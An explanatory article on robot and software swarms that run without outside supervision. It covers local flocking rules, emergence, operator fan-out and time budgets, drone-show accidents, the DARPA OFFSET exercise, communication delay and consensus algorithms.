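# Swarms that run without outside supervision, and their use where people cannot respond in time

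## What it means for a swarm to run without outside control

In robotics and computing, a swarm is a group of machines or programs whose joint behaviour arises from local interactions, with no central controller. Its members, or units, may be drones, satellites, wheeled robots or software. Each unit reacts to what it senses nearby and to messages from its neighbours, and together these reactions produce a larger pattern, such as a flock, a search line or an even spread over a field. Engineers value swarms because they can grow without a redesign and can keep working after losing members.

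Some swarms also run without outside supervision, which means that no person or system outside the group monitors or directs them while they work. The usual reason is that the task moves too fast, covers too much ground or is too far away for people to respond in time. Running without supervision is different from having no central controller. Many swarms with no central controller have a human operator who watches them closely, and some groups of machines that nobody watches are controlled entirely by one computer.

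### Where the term came from, and how local rules work

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the phrase "swarm intelligence" at a workshop in Tuscany in June 1989. Their paper, *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems*, published in 1993, applied it to groups of simple, nearly identical simulated robots that shared neither a controller nor a clock. The phrase was at first more a label than a theory, and according to *Swarm robotics* (Şahin, 2005), Beni coined it as a "buzz word" for this class of machines. By 1991 Beni and colleagues had made the idea more specific. They described the problem as building a system out of "unintelligent units" that can as a group perform "tasks requiring intelligence", in a passage quoted in *Towards self-organising robot formations*. The phrase still roughly means problem solving by a whole swarm that no single unit could do or has instructions for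 doing.

The term "swarm intelligence" soon came to cover more than robots. In *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*, a review of a 1999 book by Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz, Martinoli notes that the three extended it to any algorithm or distributed problem-solving device inspired by social insects and other animal societies. A program that finds short routes through a telephone network can therefore count as swarm intelligence, even though it involves no robots.

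The standard demonstration of local rules is older than the phrase. In 1986 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, wrote Boids, a program that simulates a flock of birds. Each simulated bird looks only at the others close to it and follows three rules:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: steer towards the neighbours' average heading.
- Cohesion: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

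One common way to turn the rules into arithmetic has each unit add three corrections to its velocity at every time step:

new velocity = old velocity + *a* × separation + *b* × alignment + *c* × cohesion

Cohesion is the arrow from the unit to the average position of its neighbours. Alignment is the neighbours' average velocity minus the unit's own. Separation is the sum of one arrow per neighbour, each pointing away from that neighbour. Each arrow can have length 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance to the neighbour, so that the closest neighbours push hardest. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set the strengths of the three rules.

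When two units are a distance *d* apart, cohesion pulls them together with strength *c* × *d*, and separation pushes them apart with strength *a*/*d*. The forces balance at *d* = √(*a*/*c*). With *a* = 4 and *c* = 1, the pair settles at a distance of 2, while alignment damps the wobble. This spacing results from the rules and is not set directly in the program. When a few hundred units follow the same rules, they can form a flock that turns and closes up its gaps, although no rule defines a flock and no unit leads it.

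### Emergence, and whether it depends on who is looking

Emergence roughly means that a property of the whole appears or changes because of interactions among the parts. There is no agreed definition more precise than that. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) uses the philosopher Mark Bedau's division into three kinds. In nominal emergence, as in a clock, anyone can trace how the parts make up the whole. In weak emergence, as in a murmuration of starlings, the whole still follows from the parts, but it is hard to see how. Strong emergence would be a whole that no account of the parts could explain; consciousness is the usual candidate.

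For machines, the important distinction is between nominal and weak emergence, which Vega and Nowzari express with an equation. Let *p* be a unit's state (such as its position), *u* the action it takes and *t* the time. If the change in *p* depends only on *p*, *u* and *t*, the unit is following a plan or drifting with the current, and any pattern is nominal. If the change also depends on *P*, the states of all the units together, the units are responding to one another and the group can start to organise itself.

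Their main example is a ring of six dots that circle a common centre at constant speed. At least four different mechanisms could produce it:

- The dots are fixed points on one turning object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round.
- They are separate objects that the same outside force carries round.
- They are robots with a one-bit sensor. A robot turns one way at full rate if it sees another robot in the cone ahead of it and the other way if it does not, and under the right conditions a circle results.
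- They are robots whose designers gave them a controller for making circles, one that uses the positions of the centre and of the neighbours.

The recorded paths can be identical in all four cases. Vega and Nowzari conclude that an observer cannot tell from the paths alone what kind of emergence is present, or whether the dots are a swarm. They consider both "emergence" and "swarm" ultimately subjective concepts, because two people watching the same dots can disagree if they know different things about them.

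Some researchers disagree, holding that emergence becomes objective once one fixes the observer's resolution (the finest difference the observer can make out) and scope (what the observer counts as part of the system). Others ask whether the whole has a property that is conceptually new compared with the parts, regardless of what anyone knows. The ring is a good reply to the first argument, because sharper eyesight would expose the merry-go-round but would not distinguish robots on fixed tracks from robots that react to each other.

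Pushing one robot out of the ring might show whether the robots respond to one another, though, because only robots that sense each other will react to the gap. Vega and Nowzari themselves note that systems that look the same can behave very differently after a disturbance. So "subjective" seems too strong. Whether the robots respond to one another is a fact about the machines, even though an observer's judgment of it depends on what the observer knows. That dependence still matters to anyone who has to supervise a swarm, because watching dots move on a screen does not reveal the rules the robots follow.

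### Who decides, and who watches

Control is decentralised when each unit decides from local information and no unit or outside computer directs the rest. A swarm is supervised when someone outside it monitors or directs it while it runs. A swarm can have decentralised control, supervision, both or neither.

| | Someone outside supervises | No one outside supervises |
|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised control** | Search robots space themselves out by local rules while a supervisor watches and moves the search area | Robots gather items by local rules alone, with nobody on the link |
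| **Central control** | A drone light show flies a single script while pilots sit at a ground station | A warehouse computer routes every robot overnight, after the staff have gone home |

The robots that gather items are an example from real research. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes simulated foraging missions in which even simple swarms, left entirely alone, outperformed human operators who steered the robots' low-level actions. The experimenters also found that people adapted better to unstructured environments. If the operator supervised the robots instead of steering them, the experiment would move one cell to the left in the table, even if the robots' own rules stayed the same.

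### Hard cases

On 25 May 2026, during the Vivid Sydney festival, 89 drones dropped out of a light show over Cockle Bay. The show features up to 1,000 drones, according to LBC (2026). DroneXL (2026) reported that 83 fell in the water and six on the boardwalk, and that nobody was hurt. The only public explanation so far comes from the operator, Skymagic, which said that the radio environment changed unexpectedly after take-off, making the drones' position readings less accurate and triggering their automatic failsafes. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2026), classed the event as an accident involving the data link and expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year.

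The way the drones hold formation suggests that they are not a swarm, although the ATSB's summary uses the words "drone swarm", as most people would. DroneXL explains that each drone keeps checking its position against satellite signals and a link to the ground, and corrects its course back to its assigned point. When a drone can no longer determine its position reliably, it stops following the show, and the usual failsafe is a controlled descent straight down, which over a harbour means into the water.

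A failed show in Melbourne in July 2023, with a different operator and model of drone, is documented in far more detail. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft) explains that designers composed the flight paths in separate software, and the crew loaded each drone with its own list of timed waypoints and colour changes. A stationary receiver near the site corrected the satellite positions, which cut the error from metres to centimetres. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so preventing collisions depended entirely on each drone being in the right place at the right time. A laptop monitored all the drones over Wi-Fi, and the pilots could use it or a hand controller to make the fleet hold position, return or land, or to cut the motors.

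This is central control, even though each drone flies its own list without waiting for orders, because someone wrote one plan for all of them in advance. Vega and Nowzari reach the same conclusion using six conditions for a swarm: several units, similar units, a group behaviour that an observer can recognise, agency, local interactions, and no leader or external control. In their table, a drone show fails the conditions on agency and on having no leader. These ratings can be disputed. A drone that corrects its own drift has at least a little agency, and the Melbourne drones could not sense each other, so they seem not to meet the condition on local interactions, which is marked as met in the table. But a single script written for every drone rules out decentralised control, whichever other conditions are met.

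The checklist is also strict. Of the 13 earlier works that Vega and Nowzari checked against it, only four met all six conditions. It excludes groups of mixed robots, which they admit is a semantic choice, and any swarm under external control. The second exclusion is hard to apply to a swarm that takes group commands. Suppose an operator sends the order "search the north bank" and the units work out among themselves who goes where. The order comes from outside, but no one outside tells any unit what to do relative to its neighbours. This is better called a decentralised swarm with supervision. Vega and Nowzari themselves think the most promising route to usable swarms is to guide a self-organising group from above, as a sheepdog guides sheep.

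Whether a swarm runs without outside control depends on how detailed its orders are. An order like "Search the north bank" leaves the units to coordinate among themselves. An operator who sends enough orders like "Unit 14, go to this point at 18:32" is coordinating the units from outside, as in a drone show. Groups in which a few designated leaders steer the rest from within fall between these two cases. Groups of military drones need the same scrutiny, whatever their makers call them.

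A language-model agent is a text-generating AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work through a task in many steps. Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has a mode that the company calls an "agent swarm". A coordinating agent splits the job into parts, creates up to 100 sub-agents to work on them in parallel, and combines the results. Despite its name, the agent swarm has a central controller, unlike a flock of starlings. If the coordinator fails, nothing else assigns the work.

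The coordinating agent is part of the team, so it doesn't count as outside supervision, and whatever misleads the other agents may mislead it too. Whether the team is supervised depends on the user, who may read along and interrupt, or may start the job and leave it running overnight. In the second case the team, like the overnight warehouse, has central control but no supervision. To make it a swarm in the proper sense, its builders would have to remove the coordinator and let the agents pick up tasks themselves, for instance by reading and changing a shared list.

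### How much a person takes part

Two vocabularies describe the degrees of supervision. In the more familiar one, a person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can watch and veto, and out of the loop if they take no part while the system runs.

Hussein and Abbass define autonomy as the freedom to make decisions, and automation as the capacity to do the task. Giving a swarm more freedom than its capacity warrants leads people to rely on it where it fails, and giving it less wastes some of that capacity. They describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicle swarms on a four-level scale, which they credit to Mi and colleagues. In manual operation, the operator makes every decision and carries out the swarm's actions. In human-oriented semi-autonomy, the swarm often relies on human instructions for its decisions. In machine-oriented semi-autonomy, it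 runs by itself most of the time and informs a person of important events. In full autonomy, it does the task without human intervention.

The two vocabularies match only loosely. A manual operator does the work rather than just approving it. Machine-oriented semi-autonomy puts a person on the loop only if that person can also stop the swarm, and they can't veto an important event if the message about it arrives afterwards. The Melbourne show belongs at this level. The drones flew the routine by themselves, the software listed small position errors for information only, and a pilot had to act on more serious errors.

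A swarm does not have to stay at one level. Designers can let the person or the software change the level, or have them share the choice. Hussein and Abbass mention an arrangement in which the software takes over that choice when time is very short. Such a swarm could be supervised throughout a quiet day, then run unsupervised for the few seconds in which something happens.

"Out of the loop" also has a second sense, which can mislead. Researchers who study human operators use it for supervisors who have so little to do that they become onlookers and are much less able to step in. An operator can therefore be officially on the loop but out of it in practice. Too much work also harms performance, which limits how many robots one person can handle.

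### Four stages at which people shape a swarm

Outside supervision refers only to supervision while the swarm is running. People also shape a swarm when they design it, decide to launch it and review what it did. The Melbourne show is a good worked example because the ATSB documented all four stages closely, although the show was not strictly a swarm.

The manufacturer had designed each drone to turn back if it crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show area, and to shut down its motors if it stayed outside. The manufacturer had also added a wind-speed reading to the pilots' screen, but no alarm.

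The drones had a wind limit of 15.6 knots. On the evening of the show, the crew measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level. The pilot in command pointed out that they had no readings from the height of the show, but launched without taking any. The crew had also spent part of the last half-hour before launch moving the whole show, with a colleague's help over the phone, because a boat's mast stood in the way of the planned route.

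Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, the software listed 45 with errors. Almost a minute and a half after giving the launch command, the pilot ordered the fleet to hold position, but the order failed because no drones had been selected to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected, but about a minute after that the laptop had lost contact with almost 400 of them. In the end, 427 of the 500 drones went into the water. The wind in the show area was more than twice the limit. The reading had been on the screen throughout, but neither pilot knew it was there.

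Investigators reviewed the screen recording and video from the site. The operator then added a second approved pilot for every show, single-drone test flights to measure the wind, and several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add the missing alarm.

Most of those remedies apply to the drones' design or launch. Only the second pilot and the alarm give people more control once the drones are in the air, and in Melbourne there was little time left by then to use it.

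If only the pilots are removed, the manufacturer still chooses the failsafes, someone still decides whether the wind is too strong to launch, and investigators still read the logs. Running without supervision normally removes only the third stage. This makes the remaining stages more important, because the swarm will respond to a hazard that nobody foresaw at the design stage with whatever rule happens to apply, and no one will be there to overrule it. The long legal argument over "meaningful human control" concerns which stages must include a human decision.

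There are exceptions. People can review little of what a swarm did if it never sends back its data, because it is too far away or an enemy has destroyed it. A defensive system that starts by itself when a sensor trips has no separate launch decision, because somebody made that decision months earlier by switching the system on. If the units change their own rules as they learn, the designers' choices determine less of what the swarm does the longer it runs.

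## When people cannot respond in time

A person can respond too late for several reasons, which need different remedies. The event may be over before anyone could react, too many decisions may fall due at once, or the person's link to the swarm may be slow or dead. Extra staff can share out the decisions, but they can't make one person think faster or a radio signal arrive sooner. The case for running a swarm unsupervised therefore depends on which of these limits applies.

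A person whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on needs about a quarter of a second to react. Supervising machines usually takes longer, because the operator has to notice a change, work out what it means, choose a response and enter it, often while busy with something else. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people needed up to seven seconds to recover from an interruption and resume their task. The paper also describes a swarm's decision cycle as normally orders of magnitude faster than a person's, though how quickly the units agree also depends on the network between them.

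### The time budget

The time budget of an event is the time between its first sign and the last moment a response can still help. For something that approaches at a steady speed, the budget is at most the detection distance divided by its speed.

Suppose a sensor detects 60 objects 5 km away, all flying towards it at 50 metres per second. They arrive in 5,000 / 50 = 100 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to judge each object gets through ten, and the other 50 arrive unexamined. One operator would need 600 seconds to judge all 60, so judging them all in time would require either six operators who split the objects evenly and without overlap, or a sensor that detects them 30 km away.

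The real budget is smaller, because the response takes time as well. If whatever the operator orders needs 40 seconds to reach the objects, only 60 seconds remain for deciding, which is enough for six judgements. In general:

number of separate decisions = (distance / speed − time the response takes) / time per decision

The number of decisions each operator can make after the alarm is the time available divided by the time per judgement, rounded down. If 5 seconds are available and a judgement takes 10, that number is zero, so six operators can make no more decisions than one.

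If the operator instead makes one decision about the whole group, it takes 10 of the original 100 seconds, and even a full minute would fit. So in this example, one operator can't approve each action individually, but a human decision is still possible. People who say that a task is "too fast for humans" often confuse being unable to approve every action with being unable to make any decision in time.

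A group decision treats different objects alike, so a single yes covers all 60, even if one turns out to be a light aircraft. Software could first sort the objects into five clusters, which the operator could judge in 50 seconds, but the operator would have no time to check the sorting. Another option is to decide in advance what the machines may do and under which conditions, as the crew of an air defence system can. This allows more time to think, but less is known about the situation at that point.

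### How many robots one person can look after

The time budget covers a single burst of events. The corresponding measure for steady supervision is fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle with acceptable performance.

Suppose a robot can work for 60 seconds after the operator turns away before its performance drops too far. That is its neglect time. Getting it back on track takes 10 seconds of the operator's attention, the interaction time. While the first robot works alone, the operator can attend to 60 / 10 = 6 others and return just as the first begins to need help. Including the first, that makes 7:

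fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, and note that earlier work put the number of robots one person could command at eight to twelve. The team, mostly engineers at the US defence company Northrop Grumman, wanted one person to command more than 150.

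They got there by commanding robots in groups instead of one at a time. When each robot works independently and needs its own commands, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. It can grow faster when the robots have to coordinate closely and the operator does the coordinating, as when two robots push the corners of one box. If a single command can go to a whole group, the effort hardly grows at all. For example, if one 10-second command serves 20 robots, each robot takes half a second of the operator's time, and the formula gives (60 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 121.

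That number depends a little on how the time spent commanding is counted. If every group needs a fresh command each 60 seconds, the operator can serve six groups, or 120 robots. If a group also counts as attended during the 10 seconds of commanding, the operator can serve a seventh, for a total of 140 robots. Either way, the gain comes entirely from the form of the command. Experiments that Hussein and colleagues review also suggest this. In a foraging task, the operator's workload did not change significantly with swarm size under three methods of steering the group as a whole, but it rose sharply when aircraft under manual control were added.

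All of these figures are upper bounds, because the formula describes an operator who never pauses, switches instantly and has robots that need help in regular rotation. In the example with 7 robots, a full round can last at most 70 seconds. If every switch adds the seven seconds that can be lost to an interruption, each robot takes up 17 seconds and only four fit.

Rest also reduces the number of robots an operator can look after. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a scheduling system that inserts idle time between tasks, because operators' performance depends on how busy they are. An operator who rests for a quarter of each round can look after five robots instead of seven.

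Requests for help also bunch together. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people remotely helped automated vehicles that had stopped at road works, and the average wait per request grew with the number of requests. The wait was shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

A group command works only if all 20 robots can use the same order. If one robot in each group has a blocked path or a low battery and needs its own 10-second command every round, the operator's time per robot doubles to one second and the fan-out falls from 121 to 61. An operator may also have to delay an order, because a swarm needs time to settle after the previous one.

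Measured fan-out can be very low. *Plan or not* (2014) reports 1.66 in a search-and-rescue task with a remote robot, and 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. By the formula, one robot took up about 60% of a person's time without planning and 43% with it.

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, compared a calculated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise at once, with how well pilots performed. Six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets that showed a miniature city, and each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones while the drones inspected buildings for seven minutes. The calculated fan-out was 10.6 drones. At three points in each session, the experimenters froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why. The pilots' average score for awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 with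 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, and was 0.61 with 15. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound because delays, poor video and higher stakes in real flights would demand more attention. They regard 5 to 10 drones as the practical range.

The pilots still got more done with more drones. Multiplying the average output per drone by the number of drones gives about 198 inspection points with 5 drones, 382 with 10 and 482 with 15. Output per drone dropped at 15, but this is weak evidence of overload, because the site had only 532 points and the drones were running out of points to inspect. But the pilots lost their grasp of what individual drones were doing. With 15, several left most of the flying to the autopilot and reacted to alerts, and one said that 15 would be workable only in the simulator. A pilot who works this way would probably miss any problem that didn't trigger an alert.

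### One commander and a hundred vehicles

A much larger test took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme on swarm tactics run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Ground robots and drones searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for people, bombs and pieces of intelligence.

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two commanders of one team, who wore virtual-reality headsets and mostly took turns. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached the overload threshold, or 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%). Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise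 a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

The overload was uneven. On the day that official visitors came, the team tried to launch all 91 of its vehicles at once, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The longest unbroken spell, the next day, lasted four and a quarter minutes. By then the communication network had been failing repeatedly and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles, so the overload came from faults rather than the number of vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams describes the overload as lasting "just for a few minutes at a time". That is reassuring for a search that takes hours, but in the example of the 60 objects, the whole event would have been over in less than half the time of the longest spell.

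The two commanders were also unusually well prepared, since both had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. Their headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so the figure for visual load came from a model of a different job, supervising a single aircraft. Stress, by contrast, probably pushed the estimates of physical load too high. About a sixth of the estimates came from a rainy day in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles, and most of the outdoor shifts mixed real and simulated vehicles.

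The commanders chose tactics, such as watching a building, but did not steer the vehicles. A central program called the dispatcher could then pick nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Humans supervised the system, which assigned vehicles centrally but left some decisions to each one.

The commanders' work became harder when they couldn't rely on the dispatcher. It assigned both real and simulated vehicles, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so one commander had to pick vehicles by hand and reported feeling "red lined". In terms of fan-out, one group command had become many individual commands again. The records also allow a rough check of the 10 seconds assumed above. On the visitors' day, the commander spent about two minutes preparing and about one minute issuing 14 orders, which averages roughly 13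 seconds per order, including preparation.

In the same exercise, one operator on the Northrop Grumman team controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta and colleagues also list a commander who made the plans, an engineer who dealt with faults, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff. Counting everyone, there were about 14 vehicles per person, although the team expects to need fewer people in the field as the hardware improves.

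In one run with 100 robots, this team's swarm detected 600 tags in about 20 minutes. A person spending ten seconds on each tag would have needed 100 minutes. The operator did not have to check the tags because software reads them easily, and nobody had to tell a soldier from a child. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could add to a commander's workload. Position errors also kept the Northrop Grumman team's ground robots from entering buildings, so that team mostly did reconnaissance. The exercise therefore showed that one person can send out and redirect a large swarm, but did not test whether that person can also make many difficult judgements.

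### When the swarm changes size

The exercise is now five years old, and the newer experiments described here took place in simulation. One concerns sudden changes in a swarm's size, such as the loss of 89 drones from the show in Sydney. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants a series of seven-second clips. In each clip, a flock of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours crossed the screen, following Boids rules. One drone vanished between two and four seconds in, and the participant then named its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. The experiment tested whether the answers depended on the size of the swarm in the previous clip as well as the current one.

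Sixteen participants saw the swarm grow or shrink by two drones at a time. Compared with clips in which the size stayed the same, they tended to rate the workload as equal or lower after a small increase, and as equal or higher after a small decrease. Hunt and colleagues call the second effect "workload residue", because some of the earlier strain seems to persist. Participants' accuracy was nearly the same whether the swarm grew or shrank.

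The other 18 participants saw jumps of 4 to 16 drones. Jumps of four produced a similar pattern in the ratings. With jumps of eight or more, the pattern faded, but accuracy began to shift, falling after large increases and rising slightly after large decreases.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change shocks the observer into a mental reset, and several participants described feeling panicked or thrown off. But with larger jumps, the workload ratings moved closer to the no-change baseline, the opposite of the original prediction. A more mundane explanation for the ratings is that people may repeat something close to their last answer when two clips look alike, and judge afresh when they don't.

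The seven-second clips were too short to show fatigue, boredom or the slow drift of attention during a long watch. The participants gave no orders, had no competing problems to choose between and faced no consequences for wrong answers. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of the monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The experiment supports the narrower claim that keeping track of individual drones is harder just after a swarm has grown a lot. This is separate from the load of a large swarm itself, which *From One to Many* (2024) also found to be higher when people interacted with more active robots. The better accuracy after large decreases may not apply to real losses, when the operator has to find out what went wrong.

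### Slow links and lost links

Even a rested operator with a single robot may respond too late if the signal takes too long to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km per second, so the delay to a drone 5 km away is negligible. The delay to the Moon is about 1.3 seconds each way, and to Mars it is between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026) reported that the probe reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026, which is about 26 billion km according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*

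The time available to respond has to cover the signal delay twice, because news of the event must reach the operator and the order must travel back. The round trip takes at least six minutes for Mars and two days for Voyager 1, not counting the time the operator needs to think. Whether this rules out a human decision depends on the event. An operator on Earth can't stop a rover from sliding into a crater, but can choose where it goes next week.

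On Earth, the network usually adds far more delay than distance does. One commander at Fort Campbell recalled that the vehicles' reported positions sometimes arrived at least half a minute late, and said, "We were flying blind." The mock town was about 305 metres across, so a drone flying at 10 metres per second could have crossed it in that time.

On a windy day during the same exercise, the team launched its mission plan at 13:31, and the commander's display showed no current positions. Some of the older drones began to fall almost at once. The commander got the display working again about four minutes after the launch and began ordering the rest of that model home at 13:37. The workload estimates rose during this time, but the delay was due to the missing data rather than the commander's speed, because the commander could not issue any orders until the data came back.

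Sometimes people cannot respond because they have lost contact with the swarm. The vehicles in the study by Adams and colleagues needed a clear line to a base station and lost contact whenever they went inside a building, so they were unsupervised for part of the mission, regardless of the plan. Designers have to choose in advance whether a robot that loses contact should carry on, wait or turn back.

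### Why slow people are a reason to automate, but not to decentralise

When people are too slow to decide, a central computer could decide instead. In the example of the 60 objects, it could assign exactly one response to each object, which is harder for units that know only what their neighbours tell them. The dispatcher did this kind of work at Fort Campbell and let one person command a hundred vehicles. The delay to Mars rules out an operator on Earth, but a single computer on Mars could direct every rover there.

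The argument for decentralised control needs a further premise about either the links between the machines or the central computer. OFFSET provides an example of each. In the system that Adams and colleagues studied, two vehicles side by side could exchange messages only if both were connected to the base station. Taranta and colleagues, whose own robots relayed messages from one to the next, note that this increased the risk of collisions. At an earlier exercise, Taranta's team also tried having the robots assign tasks by auction among themselves, so a robot that had lost contact with the control software could still take on work if it could reach other robots.

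The Northrop Grumman system still depended on a central program to turn tactics into commands. If that program failed, the operator could no longer command the swarm. Taranta and colleagues planned to fix this by running the program on the robots.

Simpler remedies can preserve central control in some cases. A spare computer can take over from a broken one, unless the same fault disables both. If the group loses touch with its base, one robot can lead for as long as it can reach the others. These remedies stop working when the group keeps splitting into fragments, as it may among concrete buildings, because no single machine can then reach all the rest. Heavy message traffic can also be a problem. When both OFFSET teams operated at the same time, the extra position reports slowed the commanders' display.

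Under decentralised control, units may duplicate work or leave gaps because they lack information about the whole task. Operators of a warehouse with reliable wiring and a standby server have little reason to accept these problems, however fast the robots move. Robots searching a collapsed building may have no alternative, because the walls keep cutting them off from their base and from one another.

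## How a swarm reaches agreement, and how fast

Without a central computer, the units have to settle everything among themselves, which takes time. How long this takes depends on what they have to agree on and which units can exchange messages.

### One cycle of a unit

In a short, repeating cycle, each unit senses its surroundings, exchanges messages with its neighbours, updates its plan and acts. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) describes an outdoor experiment with 100 drones, each of which broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second. A small computer on each drone used these messages to calculate a new velocity, which it sent to the autopilot 20 times a second. The calculation combined versions of the separation and alignment rules from Boids with a third rule that steered the drone towards its destination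 while avoiding its neighbours' projected paths.

A neighbour's message is always slightly out of date. At 6 metres per second, a drone moves 0.6 metres between two broadcasts, so the software estimated how far each neighbour had travelled since its last message.

Exchanging messages can take up most of the cycle. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight drones that checked for collisions among themselves. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcast the box and compared it with the boxes it received. If two boxes overlapped, the drone took avoiding action. One check took about half a second, including 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the broadcast. Two drones approaching each other at a combined 10 metres per second get 5 metres closer in half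 a second.

Some drones coordinate by watching each other instead of exchanging messages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, trained a neural network in simulation to steer a drone using images from a depth camera. The training objective covered only speed, distance from obstacles and smooth flight. Six real drones, each with a $21 computer, then flew through narrow gates indoors without communicating. They waited for and followed one another, although nobody had programmed them to. Relying on cameras avoids the delay of messages, but each drone can respond only to what is in its camera's view.

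### Agreeing on a number

Many tasks require the units to agree on a number, such as a common heading or altitude. A consensus algorithm is a rule by which units repeatedly adjust a value towards their neighbours' values until they agree. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the basic form, in which *x*ᵢ is the value held by unit *i*:

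rate of change of *x*ᵢ = sum of (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) over all neighbours *j*

Suppose three drones hover in a row at altitudes of 10, 20 and 60 metres, and each receives signals only from the drones next to it. At every step, each drone subtracts its own altitude from each neighbour's, adds the results, and changes its altitude by a quarter of the total. The middle drone is 10 metres above one neighbour and 40 below the other, so it climbs by (40 − 10) / 4 = 7.5 metres.

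| Step | First drone | Middle drone | Last drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 m | 20 m | 60 m |
| 1 | 12.5 m | 27.5 m | 50 m |
| 2 | 16.3 m | 29.4 m | 44.4 m |

The drones approach 30 metres, the average of their starting altitudes, even though no drone knows all the altitudes or how many drones there are. The average stays the same because each link raises one drone by as much as it lowers the other. To guarantee that the drones don't keep overshooting, the fraction has to be less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has, so less than one half here.

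The network doesn't have to be constantly connected. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a proof that the units still come to agree if the links that appear during each of a series of time intervals would together connect the whole group. In some versions of the rule, the final value depends on the order in which links come and go, so all anyone can predict is that it will lie between the lowest and highest starting values. If the group splits permanently, each fragment settles on its own value. A single unit that never changes its value draws all the others to that value, which makes a faulty unit dangerous.

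### Why the shape of the network sets the speed

The Laplacian matrix records who is linked to whom. Each unit has a row, with its number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. If *L* is this matrix and *x* the list of all values, the consensus rule becomes:

rate of change of *x* = −*L* × *x*

When the links work both ways, any disagreement is a sum of patterns that each fade at a steady rate without changing shape. These rates are the matrix's eigenvalues. The smallest is always zero because it belongs to the pattern in which all units have the same value and there is nothing to correct. In a connected network, the second-smallest is the rate of the slowest-fading disagreement, so it determines how fast the group reaches agreement.

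For a ring of *n* units, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 2 − 2 cos(360°/*n*) if each link has a strength of 1 per second. At that strength, a drone 10 metres below its only neighbour starts to climb at 10 metres per second. A ring of 10 has an eigenvalue of 0.38 and a time constant of 1/0.38 = 2.6 seconds, which is how long the slowest disagreement takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. A ring of 100 has an eigenvalue of 0.0039 and a time constant of about 250 seconds. The slowest disagreement shrinks to 1% of its original size in 12 seconds in the small ring and 19 minutes in the large one.

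In a ring, the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly is one long wave, with values above average on one side and below average on the other. In a large ring, adjacent units have almost the same value and so barely correct each other, even when values on opposite sides differ widely. A ring with ten times as many units takes about a hundred times as long to reach agreement.

Adding links speeds up agreement, and so does choosing them better. In simulations of 100 units with 300 links, Olfati-Saber and colleagues compared a regular ring, where each unit was linked to its six nearest neighbours, with a "small-world" network, where some links went to random distant units. The second-smallest eigenvalue was about 22 times higher in the small-world network. The table applies the same link strength of 1 per second to these networks.

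| Network | Links | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 10 | 0.38 | 2.6 s |
| Ring of 100 | 100 | 0.0039 | about 250 s |
| 100 units, each linked to its six nearest | 300 | 0.055 | 18 s |
| 100 units, some links to random distant units | 300 | about 1.2 | about 0.8 s |
| 100 units, all linked to each other | 4,950 | 100 | 0.01 s |

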